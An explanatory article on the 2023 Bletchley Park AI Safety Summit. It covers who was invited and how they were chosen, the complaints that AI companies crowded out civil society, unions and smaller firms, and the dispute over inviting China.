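# The Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit guest list: AI companies, civil society, China and the Musk–Sunak conversation

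## Who was at the Bletchley Park summit, and who chose them?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, called the meeting, and his government hosted it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries came, along with AI executives, academics and a few campaigners. On the first day, the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks. On the second, a smaller group backed a plan for governments to help test new AI models. The summit was deliberately small, and its guest list led to disputes over whether AI companies crowded out unions, rights groups and smaller firms, whether China should have been there, and whether Sunak should have ended the event by interviewing Elon Musk on stage.

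### A summit on frontier AI

The summit's stated subject was "frontier AI", which the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4 and its rivals. The government focused on two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over the systems. To avoid duplication, it said, it left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them, including the Council of Europe and the OECD.

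There was also a diplomatic reason. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the three forums he compared.

The summit's subject largely determined its guests. If the question is how to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the obvious people to ask are the firms that build such models, the governments that might test them and the few researchers who study the problem. The UK Government promised places for those "who have already done thinking in this area". A union that knows how scheduling software affects warehouse staff can say a lot about AI but little about this kind of risk, so people who complained about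 the guest list were usually complaining about the subject too.

It reflected a longer disagreement about which AI risks to put first. One camp prioritizes existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The other prioritizes present harms, the damage that AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance or unfair management of workers. The first camp argues that extinction can't be undone, and that safety tests have to exist before the models they are meant to test. The government made a version of this argument, saying that much more powerful models might arrive soon and that even their developers struggled to predict what they would do.

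Those who put present harms first reply that these harms are certain and have identifiable victims, while lawmakers have limited time. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that was at the summit, made this point in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. She worried that a narrow focus on long-term safety would distract from what AI was already doing to people's rights. Twelve attendees from civil society and academia said much the same in a communiqué, and more than 100 organisations and individuals outside the summit had already done so in an open letter to Sunak. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, applied the language of long-term risk to present harms. In a speech in London on the first day, which CSIS quotes, she asked whether, when a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan,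 that is not "existential for him".

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes from the chairs of the first day's roundtables, records that the group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. The group on AI in society used "existential" in a different sense, describing an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

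According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants noted that addressing one set of risks did not rule out addressing the other. That is surely right about policy in general, but it is less persuasive about a two-day meeting with a fixed number of seats, where one of the four roundtables on risks dealt with society and the other three with misuse, unexpected capabilities and loss of control.

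That balance was new for Britain. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe a decade in which official discussion dwelt on bias, transparency and jobs. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and in the same report proposed a global summit in London, on the ethical use of AI, by the end of 2019. (The three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was on the Bletchley guest list.)

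### How the government chose

The host government issued the invitations. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, started formal preparations in early September 2023. Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, then began talks with other countries and leading AI organisations.

Clifford, who ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, announced the limit on the social network X. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, he attributed it to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but he would confine the corporate places to companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that this meant shutting others out, and said the aim was to put firms with potentially dangerous systems under proper scrutiny. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister,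 said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that the venue's size was a "downside" that nonetheless imposed "focus and discipline around attendance".

The wish for focus is the more convincing reason for the limit of around 100, and the only one given in the government's published introduction. The site's capacity was also somewhat flexible. *Scaling the summit*, by FCDO Services, a government agency that helped with the event, reports that contractors put up more than ten temporary structures there. Some of those may have housed press or security rather than delegates, but the UK Government later put attendance at approximately 150, about 50% more than Clifford had announced.

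Beyond these remarks, the government seems not to have published any selection criteria, and Clifford's rule for companies does not explain why some of the firms were invited. Palantir sells data-analysis software, Darktrace sells cybersecurity and Graphcore sells chips. Helsing is a defence company and techUK is a trade association. None of them was building the most powerful models. Officials may have wanted security expertise, a British presence or companies from across the supply chain, but they have not said so.

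No freedom-of-information release appears to contain the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's deliberations over whom to invite. The department's *Response* (2024) gives its spending on the summit, £27.7 million, but nothing on invitations. The Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* contains most of that government's own correspondence about the event, with some material withheld, and shows at best one outsider's side of the exchange.

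The guest list was also not published until 31 October, the day before the summit began. When campaigners asked for names earlier that month, the department said it did not confirm attendees "this far in advance", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023), published nine days before the opening.

### The official list

That list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries.

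| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Royal Society, University of Oxford |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tencent, Palantir, techUK |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya, Ukraine |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission, OECD, UNESCO |

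Half of the 40 industry organisations on the guest list were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list also includes six of the European Union's 27 member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

These totals are only a rough guide to who attended. Each entry is an organisation, and some organisations appear more than once under different names. Oxford has three entries, for the university, its Internet Institute and its Blavatnik School of Government. Google and Google DeepMind are counted separately. The largest category, with 46 entries, combines universities with campaign groups, a public research funder and a grant-making foundation, so its total doesn't measure civil society's share. The list doesn't name individuals or show how many people each organisation sent, which sessions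 they attended or whether they spoke.

The published list is also not quite a record of attendance. It omits Chile, which the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names among the countries represented. New Zealand is on the list but joined the Declaration only in October 2024. In November 2023 Saqib Bhatti, answering for the government, told an MP who had asked for the invitation and attendance lists that the organisations "which attended" were already public, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Two months later he described the same list, more accurately, as those who had confirmed beforehand. He also promised a more detailed list once the department had dealt with data-protection rules, according to Streetguide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024). No such list seems to have followed, and the summit's official page,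 the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit*, was last updated on 31 October 2023.

### The first day

The programme for 1 November, set out in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), consisted of an opening plenary, two rounds of four roundtables and a closing panel on AI in education. The roundtables mixed guests from every category. The first round covered the risks one by one, and the second discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do.

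The roundtable chairs are among the few participants the official papers identify. Four held government posts: François-Philippe Champagne of Canada, Josephine Teo of Singapore, Donelan, and Angela McLean, the UK's chief scientific adviser. The other four came from the academic and civil society category: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. No company executive chaired a roundtable. The notes don't attribute remarks to anyone, so readers can't tell what executives said in the discussions.

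The Bletchley Declaration, published the same day, covers both sides of the dispute over risks. The 28 countries and the European Union call fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, among other concerns, "critically important", but they limit their joint agenda to frontier AI, which they say could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They undertake to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The text contains no binding rules. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every nation represented had signed. New Zealand did not sign, so either its delegation never arrived or Sunak was wrong.

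### The leaders' session

On 2 November Sunak gathered a much smaller group. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the plan beforehand. Governments and international bodies would first discuss priorities for the next five years, then companies, academics and civil society would join them to discuss testing.

The summit produced a statement on safety testing, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names eleven governments, counting the European Union as one: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) put the number of governments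 at 27, which does not match the statement. Sunak called the participating governments "like-minded", and China was not among them.

In the statement, governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where they safely could and work towards common standards. The UK contributed its new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models. The commitments were voluntary, and Axios noted that it was unclear which models they covered or when they would take effect.

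For the people in the room, the best evidence is the caption to an official group photograph, Getty Images' *BRITAIN-SCIENCE-DIPLOMACY-POLITICS-COMPUTERS-SUMMIT-AI* (2023). It places someone from nine of the ten companies beside the politicians, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. The exception is xAI, whose owner, Musk, is not in the caption. The others are:

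- Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of concentrated power in the technology industry
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment
- Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom the summit chose to lead an international report on the science of AI risk
- Eric Schmidt of the philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures
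- Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce

Axios described Kak as one of three civil society representatives at the table but did not name the other two, who were most likely Nelson and Cuéllar. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told the leaders that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She and the other experts could speak, but the testing statement lists only governments and companies as participants.

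Other ministers met separately that day. According to the October programme, Donelan was to reconvene her international counterparts "in parallel" with Sunak's group. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a second set of chairs' notes, confirms that further roundtables took place on 2 November. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired one on priorities up to 2028. Donelan chaired another on next steps, and she and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired a third. The notes don't list times or attendance, so the programme is the only evidence that these meetings overlapped with Sunak's. A country missing from the testing statement could still have had a minister on the site, though a wire report carried by Rappler said that China was not present that day.

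Few heads of government attended in person. Giorgia Meloni of Italy is the only one in the photograph besides Sunak. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also came. Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron stayed away, as Guernsey Press' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023) had reported they would. Harris represented the United States, and the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, represented France. Germany sent its economy minister, Robert Habeck, and Australia its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were due to join the leaders' session by video. The testing statement includes their representatives among the "world leaders" present, without naming them.

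## Did AI companies crowd out civil society, unions and smaller firms?

Companies had 40 of the 120 entries on the official guest list, fewer than academia and civil society combined. But the list included no trade unions and only a few rights groups, and executives outnumbered civil society representatives by about three to one in the leaders' session on 2 November. Critics outside the summit objected in an open letter to Sunak before it began, and a group of attendees objected in a communiqué on its first day.

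### The open letter

The British organisations TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter of 30 October 2023. The TUC is a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group campaigns on privacy and free expression online. According to the TUC, the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names the unions Unite, Unison and Prospect, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council.

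The letter's signatories complained mainly that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", acknowledging that there was some. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group was less careful, saying the government had "excluded" people who were experiencing harms, as was Computer Weekly, which reported the letter as saying that affected workers and communities had no representation at all.

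The letter's signatories also linked the guest list to the agenda. They argued that the summit focused on remote existential risks from frontier systems, and that the companies building those systems were now trying to shape the rules. They wrote that people were already being fired by algorithm, unfairly profiled when they applied for loans and subjected to biometric surveillance. They wanted affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table", and said that tackling these harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

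The government's timetable suggests that the summit's subject determined its guest list. The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, when formal talks with AI companies were only beginning. Companies may have influenced the choice of subject before then. Scientific American pointed out that "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on the guest list. The shared term suggests influence, but doesn't show whether the companies persuaded the government or the reverse.

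The signatories wrote their letter a day before the official guest list came out, though some of them had inside knowledge of the summit. The AI Now Institute signed the letter and attended the summit. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also signed, and its foundation was on the guest list.

### The attendees' communiqué

The attendees' statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), has twelve signatories. Seven are organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five are individuals who worked at universities or research institutes: Alondra Nelson, Camille François, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. Scientific American instead counted eleven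 organisations.

They wanted binding rules, and said governments should first enforce existing laws, then pass new ones that required independent testing, gave people redress and let regulators impose sanctions. They argued that voluntary measures had not worked, while safety rules for cars, aircraft and the life sciences had helped those industries innovate. They also said research meant to inform policy should be independent of industry, because companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

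The signatories also warned against treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main authority on the technology's dangers. They argued that this would concentrate power further and produce rules that did not fit the problem. They described themselves as "a limited few" and asked for more voices from outside the Global North. Only six of the 46 academic and civil society entries on the official list were based outside Europe and North America.

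One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, does not fit a simple division into two opposed camps, because it works on extreme risks, which the summit overemphasised according to the open letter. Its support makes sense, since mandatory independent testing would help guard against both catastrophic and discriminatory models.

The communiqué is dated 1 November, so it came before Sunak announced the safety testing plan. Amba Kak of AI Now responded to the plan in person the next day. She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national regulation. She also asked whether evaluators would have enough access, money and legal protection to be independent, and what would happen when they found harm.

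She spoke mainly about concentrated power, telling the leaders that a few companies controlled the data, chips, computing capacity and skilled staff that AI needed, and that the push for ever larger models made everyone else more dependent on those companies. She named Nvidia in chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, all of which were on the guest list. Other perspectives were useful, she said, but people representing the public should drive the conversation, not those with "direct conflicts of interest in the outcome".

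### Regulatory capture

These complaints reflect the idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard explanation that an industry has more resources than the general public and more reason to lobby, so the rules drift towards its preferences over time. The risk is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which was true of frontier AI in 2023.

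Among the summit's critics, Kak and the communiqué's signatories feared that companies would make voluntary promises instead of being bound by law, while many start-ups feared strict rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a similar concern to the start-ups'. According to Digitimes, he accused Meta's rivals, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of playing up existential risk in order to capture regulation. Hassabis called the criticism preposterous.

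The companies on the guest list were plainly not united in wanting to talk about extinction. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, said beforehand that he would push for discussion of "practical, near-term harms". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that fears of extinction dominated some discussions but by no means all, and that Meta made the optimistic case in force.

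This counts against the letter's suggestion that corporate influence explains the focus on remote risks. It weakens Kak's argument less, because companies that disagree about extinction may still all prefer voluntary commitments. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the companies' readiness to sign up to a risk-based approach "set off red flags".

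*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines a series of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. The participants, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, used their accounts of AI's past and future to support particular forms of regulation and dismiss others. The study makes the critics' worry about Bletchley reasonable, though it can't show what senators would have concluded from different witnesses.

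### Who had the civil society seats?

The complaint about civil society combines three claims: that it had too few seats, that the seats went to the wrong groups, and that those present had too little influence when it mattered. The official list can help with the claims about seats and groups. Sorting the 46 entries under "academia and civil society" by each organisation's main activity gives these totals:

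| Main activity | Entries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 26 | Oxford, Stanford, the Royal Society, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Alan Turing Institute and 21 others |
| Think tanks and funders | 7 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Brookings, Carnegie Endowment, Collective Intelligence Project, Open Philanthropy, Partnership on AI, RAND |
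| AI safety groups | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Rights or advocacy groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, AI Now, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, RealML |
| Unions | 0 | None |

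Some of these placements are debatable. The Ada Lovelace Institute could count as a think tank, and the African Commission is an African Union body, not a campaign group. Removing both leaves five rights groups. Open Philanthropy funds a good deal of AI safety research and could be counted as a safety group, which would bring the number of safety groups to seven.

According to Tech Monitor, Clifford wrote in October that the summit's about 100 attendees would be "roughly split" between ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and international civil society. On the official list, industry has 40 entries, while civil society outside the universities and research institutes has 20, even counting a government research funder. The entries don't count individual attendees, so the real ratio may have been different. Still, the claim that civil society had too few seats looks right by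 the organisers' own standard.

The government said space was limited. That justifies a cap but not the complete absence of unions, especially as the organisers went well over their own limit.

The claim that the wrong groups were invited is only partly right. Critics of the industry attended, some from rights groups and others from universities and think tanks, and there were about as many rights groups as safety groups. The list lacked organisations with a mass membership. The Ada Lovelace Institute can study software that manages warehouse staff, but it can't speak for those staff as a union could have, because they didn't elect it and can't instruct it.

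One of the first day's roundtables covered AI's effects on society, including inequality, and its notes mention economic opportunity. A union would have had something to contribute to that discussion, even if the government could argue that working conditions were outside the summit's scope.

The critics are most persuasive about influence on 2 November, when civil society had no part in the UK Government's safety testing statement. The companies had to be present because a voluntary plan to test their models could not work without them, but that does not explain why so few people were there to question their executives.

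### Smaller firms and open-source developers

Start-ups began to complain in early October, when Clifford announced his rule for the company places. Ekaterina Almasque of the investment firm OpenOcean told Tech Monitor that leaving out prominent start-ups would deprive decision-makers of critical input. *What do startups want from the AI Safety Summit?* cites government data showing that 88% of British AI businesses had fewer than 50 employees. In the same article, James Clough, co-founder of the legal technology company Robin AI, said that many people saw safety regulation as a "cynical ploy" by big technology companies to capture the sector. He suggested that inviting younger firms would help prevent such capture and change the perception.

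Clifford answered that companies with a narrower focus than the frontier developers "should be free to innovate". If governments kept to that, most start-ups would escape the rules they feared. The start-ups objected that they would have to trust governments and large companies to decide correctly which companies the rules should cover.

The published list included more small firms than the complaints had suggested. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, and classed 18 as large and established and 16 as start-ups or scale-ups. Those 16 tended to be older and bigger than most start-ups and scale-ups. Faculty AI, for example, dated from 2014. King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* includes one academic's claim that start-ups were missing from the detailed discussions. That was wrong, unless the academic meant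 the leaders' session, and even there the testing statement includes Mistral, a French company less than a year old.

The firms left out were mostly those that use AI for a particular purpose. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare start-up Oxford Immune Algorithmics, feared that large companies with a commercial agenda would dominate. Victor Botev of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai said in the same article that smaller firms and open-source developers went unheard on regulation. The article also includes a more favourable view of the summit from Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, which was on the guest list.

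Open-source developers publish their models for others to use and change. They worried that if governments decided powerful models were too dangerous to release openly, only companies with closed models could build them. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, issued on 31 October, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories included people from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which were all on the guest list, and at least six people behind the attendees' communiqué.

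Open-source developers were therefore at the summit, and the discussion touched on their concern. The UK Government's notes from the first day acknowledge that open models help research and transparency, but add that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. Afterwards, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* credited the summit with "some welcome reframing" but criticised its emphasis on self-regulation and its hints of support for licensing large models.

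### The government's consultation

In its fullest reply to critics, the UK government said the summit was only part of the conversation. According to its summary of the preparatory work, it planned 24 events before the summit and heard from hundreds of people and organisations. Its partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and ministers attended most events. Donelan also hosted a roundtable with civil society groups.

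Participants at those events raised many of the critics' concerns, including bias, job losses and monopoly power, and some warned that complex rules could lead to regulatory capture by large foreign companies. But the summary doesn't name the participants or mention unions. The consultation also began only after the government had published the summit's objectives, so participants could add to the discussion of frontier AI but were too late to argue for a different summit.

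A separate programme, the AI Fringe, ran in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November and covered a wider range of AI issues than the summit. Cantwell-Corn announced in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that the open letter's three organisers would speak at a forum in London the day before the summit. These events gave critics an audience outside the summit.

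Labour, then the main opposition party, also complained about being left out. Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, said in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* that the government had told the party nothing and that she was relying on contacts in industry, academia and civil society. She also worried that big technology companies would have too much influence on Sunak. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, confirmed that the government had not invited him or his frontbench colleagues. Governments seldom take the opposition to international meetings, but this one could have briefed Labour privately without giving it a seat. Eight months after the summit, Labour won the general election and Kyle became technology secretary.

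### Did the critics who attended have any influence?

Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, thinks AI companies did crowd out civil society, unions and smaller firms. In the Deccan Herald in 2026, she called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but she thought its few civil society guests had influenced the chair's summary of the discussions.

Several passages in that summary match what the critics wanted. The UK Government records that multiple participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Participants also discussed market concentration. They discussed testing models in use as well as in development, because some risks depend on the setting. According to the notes from the first day, Donelan's own roundtable concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate".

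The clearest link is through Schaake, who signed the communiqué and chaired the roundtable on society. The roundtable's notes include calls for evaluations that account for real-world use and for citizens to sit on government advisory boards. Elsewhere the overlap is harder to interpret, because the notes don't attribute remarks and other people had reasons to say the same things. For instance, the European Union was already negotiating a binding AI law.

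The chair's summary also puts binding rules among "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. The safety testing statement includes significant societal harms among the things tests should cover, but it has no penalties or enforcement. The critics' demands were recorded as part of the discussion but did not become commitments.

### Did wider invitations help later?

The Seoul summit of May 2024 largely kept Bletchley's format, but Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 admitted many more people. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares the hosts' arrangements for participation. France set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. India added expert groups and accredited side events, and opened the summit to the public.

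Civil society still had little say over decisions. France restricted access to the main summit, and the Indian organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and executives. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups speak on more panels but are still largely excluded from setting agendas. Their organisations want a larger role, so they are not neutral, but Tennison also reported that most attendees in Delhi could not get into the main day's programme.

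Although Tennison's organisation helped to coordinate the open letter, she now thinks Bletchley came closer than any later summit to securing concrete government commitments and to putting AI's advocates face to face with their critics. She says investment and national champions drove the agenda in Paris, and the aim in Delhi was to get people to adopt AI. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* similarly argues that academics have lost ground as the summits turned to growth and commercial opportunity.

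Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) for keeping the core of the summits small. They accept that a broad meeting has more legitimacy, but think it struggles to agree on anything specific. They propose two tracks. In one, about 16 leading AI powers, including China, would negotiate over the most advanced systems, with the main AI companies as members or observers. In the other, a wider group would discuss AI's public benefits and effects on society. They argue that companies belong in the core group because companies have the technical knowledge and would have to carry out what the group agreed.

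Velasco and colleagues published the memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, so they could not draw on what happened there or in Delhi. Some later events fit their prediction: the United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris declaration, and Delhi's commitments were voluntary. But Bletchley's were voluntary too, and by 2025 the United States had a new president and the hosts had new priorities, so the longer guest lists may have had little effect. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked for Google DeepMind, which would probably get a place in the core group. Velasco and colleagues also note that they don't all endorse every recommendation.

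The argument for a small meeting is reasonable, but it doesn't justify putting civil society in the other room. Unions and rights groups can't test a frontier model, but they can press companies on whether they have kept their promises. That matters because, as Hickok and colleagues point out, the summits have no formal system for checking. Two or three more of these groups would not have made the leaders' session at Bletchley unmanageable.

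## Should China have been invited, and what part did it play?

The British government invited China over the objections of senior Conservatives. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who spoke in the opening plenary. It backed the Bletchley Declaration the same day but did not join the safety testing statement on 2 November. Accounts differ over what Wu did that day, but he was probably in a ministerial meeting that ran alongside Sunak's leaders' session.

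### The row over the invitation

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September 2023, a week after news broke that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied it. According to HuffPost UK, some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat", while Sunak would go no further than calling it an "epoch-defining challenge". Cleverly argued that the government could not protect the public from the risks of AI if it excluded a leading AI nation. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already told the Daily Mail that China should stay away because it was not part of the "free world", and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak".

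The argument resumed on 26 October, six days before the summit. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed that China had accepted, though LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that ministers would wait and see who turned up. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, then published a letter asking Sunak to reconsider, much of which is quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded Sunak that in 2020 Dowden, as digital secretary, had decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. She also said it would be unreasonable to expect China to keep to what was agreed at the summit.

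Sunak (2023) defended the invitation the same day in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and called the invitation the right thing to do, though not the easy one.

Not all of the party's China hawks agreed with Truss. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, told Forrest and Devlin (2023) that the invitation was "broadly good news" (*Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). He accepted that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but didn't want to shut it out before the conversation had begun.

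### Were the objections good ones?

Truss's concern about state control had some basis. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Oxford researcher Sihao Huang said that China was doing cutting-edge research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, somewhat against the values in the international agreements it signs. But the summit was mainly about misuse and loss of control, and governments that disagree about civil liberties can still share an interest in preventing a pandemic. The Huawei comparison is even weaker, because ministers had worried about Chinese equipment inside Britain's phone networks, and attending a conference doesn't give China that kind of access.

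Her claim that China would break its word is a poor reason to refuse to talk, though it is a reason not to rely on Chinese promises. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out to Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons despite poor relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more pessimistic. He said American diplomats often complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of common interests such as climate and space debris. The nuclear cooperation Trager cited also relies on international inspections of civilian nuclear sites, and no such system existed for AI in 2023.

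People who mostly wanted China there raised a more practical objection. Before the summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI held a small expert workshop on what it should try to achieve. Garfinkel and Heim drew on that discussion in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* and listed three possible drawbacks of inviting China: other countries and organisations might be less keen to come, participants might disagree more, and they might talk less freely about some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room. They thought smaller side meetings would partly solve the problem.

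Besides pointing out that AI risks cross borders, they argued for inviting China because they expected that global rules would probably fail without it, and that export controls on advanced chips would only delay its ability to build dangerous models. The OECD and the G7 would exclude China by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. They also argued that China would be more willing to accept rules it had helped to write, and that its own AI policy was still flexible but might not stay that way.

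In 2023, China did not appear to be at the AI frontier. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that Baidu's ErnieBot, the main Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT, lagged behind it, sometimes even on prompts in Chinese. That could have been a reason not to invite China, but Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, later argued that it made the timing good. In ChinaTalk's 2024 interview *Matt Clifford*, he said that China "felt very behind" in late 2023 and so had a reason to talk. He doubted that even the Bletchley Declaration would have been possible by the following May, after Chinese confidence had recovered.

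The objections are better arguments for limiting China's role than for excluding it. Britain gave up little by inviting a vice minister to a plenary and some roundtables, provided that it could hold sensitive talks elsewhere. It also stood to gain. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit opened, noted that several G7 leaders were expected to miss it and that China's presence would help Britain assert itself in AI governance.

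### The Chinese guests

Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government decided early on to invite China because an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible without it. He and colleagues went to Beijing and found they were "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, staff gave them a presentation on models copying and improving themselves, and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck by how closely these risks matched the ones on Western AI safety researchers' lists.

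He said the British team tried to include Chinese companies and academics as well as officials, "within the range of limitations", but did not explain what the limitations were. China was keen for them to attend. Five of the 120 entries on the UK Government's list were Chinese: the Chinese government, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety. Neither Baidu nor the Beijing Academy of AI was on the list. Baidu's absence is odd given Clifford's rule that corporate places should go to the companies building the most powerful models, though it may have declined an invitation.

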